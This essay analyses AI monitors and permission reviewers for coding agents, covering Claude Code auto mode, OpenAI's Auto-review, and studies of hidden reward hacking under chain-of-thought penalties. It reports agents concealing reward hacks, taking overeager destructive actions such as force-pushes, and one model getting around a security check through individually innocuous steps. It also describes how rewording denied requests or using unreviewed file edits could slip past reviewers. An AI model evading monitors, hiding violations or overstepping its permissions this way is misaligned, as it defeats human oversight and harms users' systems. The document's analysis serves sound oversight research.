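AMIDES is a learned detector, trained on examples instead of built from hand-written conditions. Researchers have been defeating learned models in the laboratory for years. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. A machine-learning conference had just accepted all nine defences, and the paper circumvented seven. In a position paper, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write that later evaluations showed most such improvised defences to be flawed, and warn that research on language models could repeat the pattern.

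Many of these laboratory attacks use the model's gradient, a calculation that shows which small changes to an input would most affect the output. Computing it directly requires access to the model's internals. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), a team that included researchers from Meta and Norton, argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that "actual attackers use simple tactics" instead. They reviewed the literature and studied both 100 phishing pages built to evade detection and the entries to a 2021 anti-phishing contest.

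Network intruders are even more constrained. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that they can't inspect or query a deployed detector. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an intruder can't change one freely. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) considers evasion especially impractical when the detector keeps changing. Carlini (2021), in *Attacks that matter*, made a similar point about malware detectors, which attackers have almost no chance to query.

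One reply is that attackers don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who searches by trial and error instead. That attacker still has to learn which attempts failed, so the disagreement is largely about how much feedback an attacker can get.

The laboratory studies support the claim that a capable opponent with enough access can find weaknesses in learned detectors, but they can't show how often this happens in practice. The phishing evidence shows which tactics real attackers have found worthwhile, so it is a better guide to what a security team should defend against first. It doesn't show that learned detectors are robust, because attackers have no reason to use sophisticated tactics while simple ones work, and they may start using them once defenders have blocked the simple ones.

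Phishers also lose unusually little when a page is blocked, and they learn something about the filter. An intruder inside a network, by contrast, may lose access after one mistake. The evidence is also from 2022 or earlier. AI agents have since carried out attacks themselves, and they can do tedious searching with little human effort, so sophisticated evasion has probably become easier.

An agent under review may get more feedback than an intruder does. The Codex reviewer explains its denials, which helps an honest agent find a safer path but also reveals what the reviewer objects to. If each reworded version of a harmful request had an independent 20% chance of approval, at least one of twenty attempts would almost certainly get through. Codex's limit of three denials in a row would reduce that chance to 49%.

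### Concealment without intent

An agent can become good at evading its monitor without wanting to. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score includes a penalty for violations that a monitor detects, undetected violations still earn their full reward.

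Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses this incentive. Training can favour breaking a safety rule whenever this earns more on average, after penalties, than following it. In this invented example, completing the task earns 1 point:

| Approach | Chance of completing the task | Chance of a penalty | Average score if the penalty is 1 | Average score if the penalty is 3 |
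|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 40% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Break it openly | 90% | 80% | 0.10 | −1.50 |
| Break it in a way the monitor rarely notices | 90% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With the smaller penalty, training discourages open violations and rewards hidden ones. Tripling the penalty makes obedience the best approach until the model happens to find a violation that the monitor detects only 10% of the time, which would score 0.60. If the monitor also wrongly flagged 5% of obedient attempts, the average score for obedience under the larger penalty would fall to 0.25, below the 0.30 for hidden violations.

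Baum concludes that more training can make an agent better at evading the monitor and so reduce safety. The argument is about incentives, and it doesn't establish whether or how quickly a real model would find the hidden option.

### Google's accidental experiment

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacks was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways to score well without properly doing the task.

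Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The model openly discussed shortcuts much less often (hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent), but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that catches every hack the reasoning mentions, and no others, would have caught 89% of hacks at the start of the run and 64% at the end, with no change to the monitor. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A team that only counted suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

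In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though the size of the effect could differ in a larger model or a longer run. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

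Earlier work at OpenAI had similar results. *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training reward could produce more capable and better-behaved agents when the training pressure was low, but that under enough pressure the models learned to hide their intent. The blogger thezvi explains this result in *The Most Forbidden Technique* and advises never training on the signal used to detect misbehaviour.

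Training against a model's chain of thought (CoT) is harder to avoid than it sounds, because developers can do it by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such mistakes. It warns that later models could inherit the effects if developers use the affected models' reasoning to start their training. It also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on monitoring reasoning in its risk report.

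A model can do all of this without plotting against its developer. Bronson Schoen of the safety organisation Apollo Research, interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, thinks current models mostly seek reward, but that a model with a lasting goal of its own could behave identically. The distinction matters for what developers do next, because correcting the score should help with a model that only seeks reward, while a model with its own goal might behave well only until training ends.

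### How intruders and models learn

An AI agent can therefore be an adaptive opponent in practice even if it has no hostile aim. But it adapts differently from an intruder, and differently during training than in use:

| | Human intruder | Agent in training | Agent in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of lessons | Public rules, private rehearsal and earlier attacks | Scores on a great many attempts | Denials and results within a session |
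| Cost of a failed attempt | Possible loss of access | A lower score, while the developer pays for the computing | A blocked action or an interrupted session |
| How long a lesson lasts | As long as the intruder remembers it, and others can learn it | Until further training removes it, in every copy of the model | Usually until the session ends, unless the agent keeps notes or the developer trains on the transcript |

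During training, an AI system can come across rare behaviour that an intruder would have to work out. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 hides a violation. An intruder who attacks 50 companies would probably never make such an attempt by chance, but a training run of 100,000 attempts would include about 100 and could reward every one.

An intruder can keep adapting after a defender changes the detector, whereas a released model has usually stopped training. Developers can therefore reserve one monitor that the model is never trained against. The protection is only partial. Monitors tend to share blind spots, so a habit that hides violations from one may hide them from another. And if a developer trains several versions and releases the one that the reserved monitor flags least, that selection brings back some of the pressure towards evading it.

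Developers can also replay an incident by returning an agent to the moment before a violation and running it again a hundred times, changing one detail. No SOC can do this with an intruder. If the agent skips a safety check in 60 runs when the user mentions a deadline and in 5 when the user doesn't, the deadline is probably part of the cause. A commenter on *Why did my model do that*, a post about diagnosing misbehaviour, expects such comparisons to matter more as models get away with seeming confused, and urges caution about concluding either that a model is misaligned or that it is merely confused.

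Before release, developers can give testers full knowledge of the monitor and have them look for harmful actions it misses. This lets the defender rehearse attacks in private, as intruders do. Testing the agent itself is less conclusive, because a model that can tell safety training from ordinary work may learn to follow the rules only during safety training, as Baum points out.

Retraining is the developer's most powerful advantage and the easiest to misuse, because fewer flags afterwards could mean that the model behaves better or that it hides bad behaviour better. A second monitor that played no part in the retraining can help distinguish the two. Suppose both monitors flagged 5% of sessions before retraining. If the monitor used in retraining now flags 1% and the second still flags 5%, the model has probably learned to avoid the first monitor's flags without giving up the behaviour.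 If both rates fall, the model's behaviour may have improved, or it may have learned to hide from both monitors, and developers would need to check the results of its work directly.

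## Operating records of AI reviewers for coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have used AI models to review real coding work since at least late 2025, and both have published figures on the results. Unlike most experiments, these records cover ordinary projects and users, but each company decides what to count and publish.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). They could avoid the requests by setting up a sandbox, which took work, or by switching off all the checks. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier (here a language model with instructions about what to block) decides instead of the user.

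The agent can read and search files without review by the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and undo those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

Anthropic leaves tool outputs out of its classifier's input because they may contain planted instructions. When it included them along with the agent's messages, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. The classifier missed the least when Anthropic also left out the user's messages, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

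The classifier's quick first stage is instructed to block an action when in doubt. If the slower second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

After its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, it ended unattended runs at that point because there was nobody to ask. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, says that the agent now keeps working without the blocked action. This is convenient when the blocks are mistakes, but it also lets an unattended agent try more variants of a blocked action.

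### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured the first stage alone and then both stages together:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

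The second stage removed about 95% of the false alerts and upheld about 89% of the flags on overeager actions, much like the hypothetical second reviewer in the earlier calculation of serial review. Without the second stage, auto mode would be hard to use. If a session sends 30 harmless actions to the classifier and errors are independent, the first stage alone would block at least one in 93% of sessions, compared with 11% when both stages are used.

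The 17% figure is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. (No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The 52 cases come from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overeager action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the first stage, so results may be worse on new cases.

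In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the code's recorded history. The user never mentioned force-pushing, but the classifier treats the request as permission. A security analyst makes a similar mistake when closing a real alert as a benign trigger because some authorised work seems to explain it. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

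### Comparing auto mode with people

A 17% miss rate may still be better than what people manage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They did coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Auto mode then judged the same commands:

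| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Combining the two would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. Testers blocked 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

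The testers also did worse as requests accumulated. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. SOC analysts have long described this kind of fatigue, and the experiment on impossible-travel alerts was too short to test it properly. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous request appeared. If careless testers click faster and get through more requests, they would make up more of the later group, and fatigue would explain only part of the drop.

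The result applies to developers whose main task is something other than reviewing requests. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts without AI caught more than 80% of the malicious emails, but judging emails was their only task. Anthropic's testers were trying to write code, and the requests interrupted them. They also had none of their own data at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects.

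Still, Claude Code's real users aren't obviously more careful, since they approve 97% of permission requests. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, but the difference suggests that people review an occasional decision about the whole task more carefully than frequent small ones.

Anthropic reports only the misses from this experiment, not how many harmless requests the testers or auto mode blocked. By that measure, a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-positive rate suggests that auto mode blocks few harmless requests, but that rate comes from an earlier test on different traffic.

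The company also has an interest in the result. It published the experiment while announcing that auto mode would become the default, and reported in the same announcement that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. A modest bias could not explain a gap of 75 percentage points. But a classifier with a list of dangerous commands should do best on clearly dangerous ones.

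### Tests against deliberate attacks

Anthropic also paid outside groups to attack auto mode. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the ones that worked, mostly by giving it more information about the project. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

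A prompt injection test by Trajectory Labs provides little evidence of how well auto mode stops attacks, because the attacks almost never succeeded even without it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. When Claude models ran with no checks at all, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models.

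The same test gives better evidence about OpenAI's reviewer, because OpenAI's agent was easier to attack without one. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these figures. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security that year, hoped the Claude results were right but wanted more independent confirmation.

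### An independent test with ambiguous permissions

Researchers who did not build auto mode measured a much higher miss rate. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, and delete old files or branches (separate lines of work on a project's code). For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The agent may cancel only that user's job for that ticket in the right part of the cluster, and must not touch similar jobs that the researchers placed nearby.

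Across these tasks, Claude Code attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised ones.

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the classifier did not review. When the usual command for a task was missing, the agent often edited the file in which the benchmark stored its list of jobs or objects. Claude Code allowed all 93 of these edits without review because they were inside the project folder, and 51 of them were unauthorised. Of the 91 unauthorised actions that the classifier did review, it missed 64 (70.3%). The unreviewed edits therefore account for about 11 points of the 64-point difference.

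The benchmark may exaggerate this gap, because editing a text file in a project wouldn't normally cancel a colleague's job on a real cluster. But some companies keep the configuration of live systems in project files, and editing those files can matter as much as running a command.

The rest of the difference comes mainly from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions an agent took in ordinary work that somebody recognised as going too far. Ji and colleagues deliberately made the permitted and forbidden targets hard to tell apart, and they warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's. Both figures could be right. Nobody has measured how common each kind of case is in real use. If a tenth of overeager actions resembled the benchmark and the rest resembled Anthropic's cases, auto mode would miss about 23% of them. If half resembled the benchmark, it would miss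 49%.

Auto mode also only slightly increased the share of these tasks that Claude Code completed safely, from 29.7% without any checks to 32.8%. The test used one agent model and the April version of the classifier. Another Claude model judged whether each action was authorised, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

### When nobody has stated the rule

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later study on the same benchmark, suggests that many of these misses were not failures of judgement. It tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, which missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the unauthorised actions respectively. They blocked authorised actions about as often as unauthorised ones, so the test gave no clear evidence that they could tell the two apart.

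But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool output. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying whose, while the benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. No reviewer could have known the rule from the material it had, although a cautious one could have asked.

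The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, for instance that the agent could delete only development files that belonged to a user called Alex and to the login system. They had the reviewers judge the same recorded actions again:

| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
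| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code's miss rate on the original requests is 67% here and 54% in the first test because the reviewer gave different verdicts on the same 24 actions. In another repeat it missed 42%.)

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold would usually reduce one and increase the other. Using a stronger reviewing model didn't reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused all 197 second-stage requests and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. In the prompt-injection tasks, the same refusals raised the number of authorised actions blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

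SOC analysts lack context in the same way, but coding agents have an advantage because they can read the rule too. With the original requests, between 13 and 54 of each agent's 128 tasks ended with an unauthorised change. When the researchers reran all the tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents even proposed an unauthorised action.

A company would probably see a smaller improvement, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key, while real users would forget some and misstate others. Yang and colleagues also note that every unauthorised action came from an agent trying to help, so the results don't apply to an agent trying to get past its reviewer.

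Showing the reviewer what the agent's tools had returned also helped once the limits were clear. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identification number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. Across ten model settings, misses on such cancellations fell from 60% to 4% when the reviewers could read those results. Claude Code's classifier can't read tool results, which protects it from instructions planted in them but also hides evidence it needs.

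Anthropic has partly worked around this problem. Before a command that might destroy unsaved changes runs, Claude Code now checks for such changes itself and gives the result to the classifier. It could perhaps look up a job's owner in the same way.

Codex's remaining errors had another cause. Its reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 30 medium-risk actions a low rating for authorisation but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. That is a poor policy when the action affects a colleague's work, though it may be sensible for a scratch file.

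### What a high approval rate can reveal

OpenAI's Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions described earlier, it reviewed 720 and denied seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had already approved, so it rarely blocks acceptable actions. The share it wrongly denied may be lower than 0.9%, because users approve nearly everything and don't always understand what they approve. Trębacz and colleagues also report a rate of 99.93% for all actions, but most of those stayed inside the sandbox and were never sent to Auto-review.

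An approval rate is a very poor measure of how many harmful requests a reviewer misses. Suppose 20 of 10,000 requests are harmful. One reviewer denies 18 of them along with 72 harmless requests, and another denies two of them along with 88 harmless ones. Both approve 99.1% of requests, but the second misses 18 harmful ones, nine times as many as the first. The approval rate does limit how many harmful requests a reviewer can have caught. If 3% of requests were harmful, a reviewer that denied only 0.9% of all requests must have missed at least 70% of the harmful ones.

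Denials are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that auto mode was useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions, all harmless, would still have a 10% chance of a denial.

OpenAI measured detection on synthetic cases it knew to be harmful, because its real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Adding destructive deletions and data tampering lowered the rate for prompt injections to 90.2%, although the researchers often agreed with Auto-review that the actions it allowed weren't serious. It is unclear whether the synthetic cases are as hard to judge as real ones, and the results with unstated permissions suggest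 that the wording of the request could change the figures a great deal.

### A code reviewer that prefers to stay quiet

OpenAI's code reviewer reads a finished change and comments on possible bugs. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately gave up some detection for higher precision, because developers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. A comment is worth making when this quantity is positive:

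$$P(\text{correct})\times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose that a correct comment saves an hour, checking it takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The reviewer should then comment when it is at least 21% sure. If catching the bug saves 1,000 minutes instead, the threshold falls to 1.5%. Favoring precision therefore makes more sense for ordinary bugs than for rare sabotage or serious security holes. Trębacz and colleagues let developers adjust the balance between false alarms and missed bugs with written instructions.

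The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. The 46% and 53% figures roughly measure precision, though an author might ignore a correct comment or make a needless change in response to a wrong one. They don't measure bugs in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that received no comment.

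OpenAI tested detection only on bugs that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the test couldn't include bugs that both versions miss. The reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in human code than in Codex's code. The two sets of bugs differ, so Codex's bugs may just have been harder to find. But the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, and the result is also what one would expect if the reviewer shares the author's blind spots.

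OpenAI says that fewer pull requests now need a bug fix after developers merge them, which is encouraging because this measure doesn't depend on the reviewer's own verdicts. But OpenAI gives no figures, and it warns that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee. Microsoft's analysts deferred to benign verdicts in the same way.

### From single actions to whole sessions

Reviewing each action separately misses harm that comes from several actions combined. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model got around a security check through steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access to the model.

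The company then added a monitor that follows everything the agent has done so far in the session. If the agent appears to be evading a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. The monitor Tarre described in March also read whole sessions, but this one can intervene while the agent is still working.

Security teams reached a similar conclusion when they adopted risk-based alerting. Auto mode's classifier also uses some of a session's history, although it evaluates one action at a time. Its input includes earlier tool calls, so when an agent runs a harmful script it wrote earlier, the classifier can evaluate the script's contents.

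To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, though OpenAI gives no counts, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI had also used the failures it observed to improve the model and build new evaluations, so the replay shows that the safeguards work on familiar problems but is weaker evidence about new ones. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the first weeks after it restored access, but it could have missed any that got past the monitor.

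The first version of OpenAI's monitor was deliberately conservative, and the company has since tuned it to interrupt people less often. OpenAI says this didn't weaken the safeguards, which is possible if the monitor has become better at telling good sessions from bad ones. But Anthropic's second stage reduced false alerts and missed more bad actions, and OpenAI hasn't published its rates of false alerts or misses from before and after the tuning. SOC engineers face the same difficulty when they adjust a rule to alert less often.

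Long sessions also make it harder to keep the user's instructions in force. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and trained them to do better. In Claude Code, if a user tells the agent not to push any code, the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier rereads the restriction from the conversation each time, so the restriction can lapse if Claude Code drops that message when condensing a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that blocks the action before it reaches the classifier.

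### Exceptions that users write

Claude Code users were already turning off permission requests before auto mode became the default. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking them, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any script in a language such as Python, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all the checks off.

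Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, which removes the most dangerous exceptions without waiting for users to review them. Narrower rules stay in effect, so a command that matches one still skips the classifier, even if it contains a harmful detail that the rule's author didn't foresee. Users can turn on a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, but each command then takes longer.

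Exceptions can also build up in auto mode, much as they did in the Sigma rules. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, users can describe trusted destinations and permitted actions in plain English. When the classifier has blocked several actions and the user has listed no trusted destinations, Claude Code offers to draft the entries from the project's files and recent commands. The user must accept or reject the whole draft and can edit single entries only afterwards. Someone who has just been interrupted several times may well accept it without reading it.

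Anthropic's classifier ignores exceptions stored in the project's own settings files, so a downloaded project can't grant itself permission. A separate command reviews custom rules and points out ambiguous ones. But a developer's exception can override the organisation's ordinary blocking rules, and the guide describes no expiry date for any entry. Users can also easily delete the built-in rule against leaking data by accident, if they write a new list of absolute prohibitions and forget to include the defaults.

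When ordinary work keeps triggering reviews in Codex, OpenAI recommends first adjusting the sandbox to cover that work, for instance by opening one extra folder, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve the same requests. A folder permission has a more definite scope than a written exception, but it is still an exclusion, so the reviewer no longer checks what the agent does in that folder.

### Harm that got through

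Account owners and others told the Illinois supercomputing centre about attacks that its monitor had missed. Developers would probably notice if a coding agent deleted a branch, but they might never find out that it had leaked a password. The closest thing to a count of such harm comes from Anthropic, which looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

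The comparison favours auto mode, but users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on riskier systems. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. Suppose each setting had 10 seriously harmful sessions among 10,000, and the systems flagged all of them, along with 150 harmless sessions under manual approval and 400 in auto mode. Seriously harmful sessions would then make up 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two settings were equally safe.

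A random sample of all sessions would avoid the second problem but would have to be very large. If one session in 1,000 were seriously harmful, a team that read 3,000 sessions from each setting would expect to find about three harmful ones in each, too few to tell whether one setting was twice as safe as the other.
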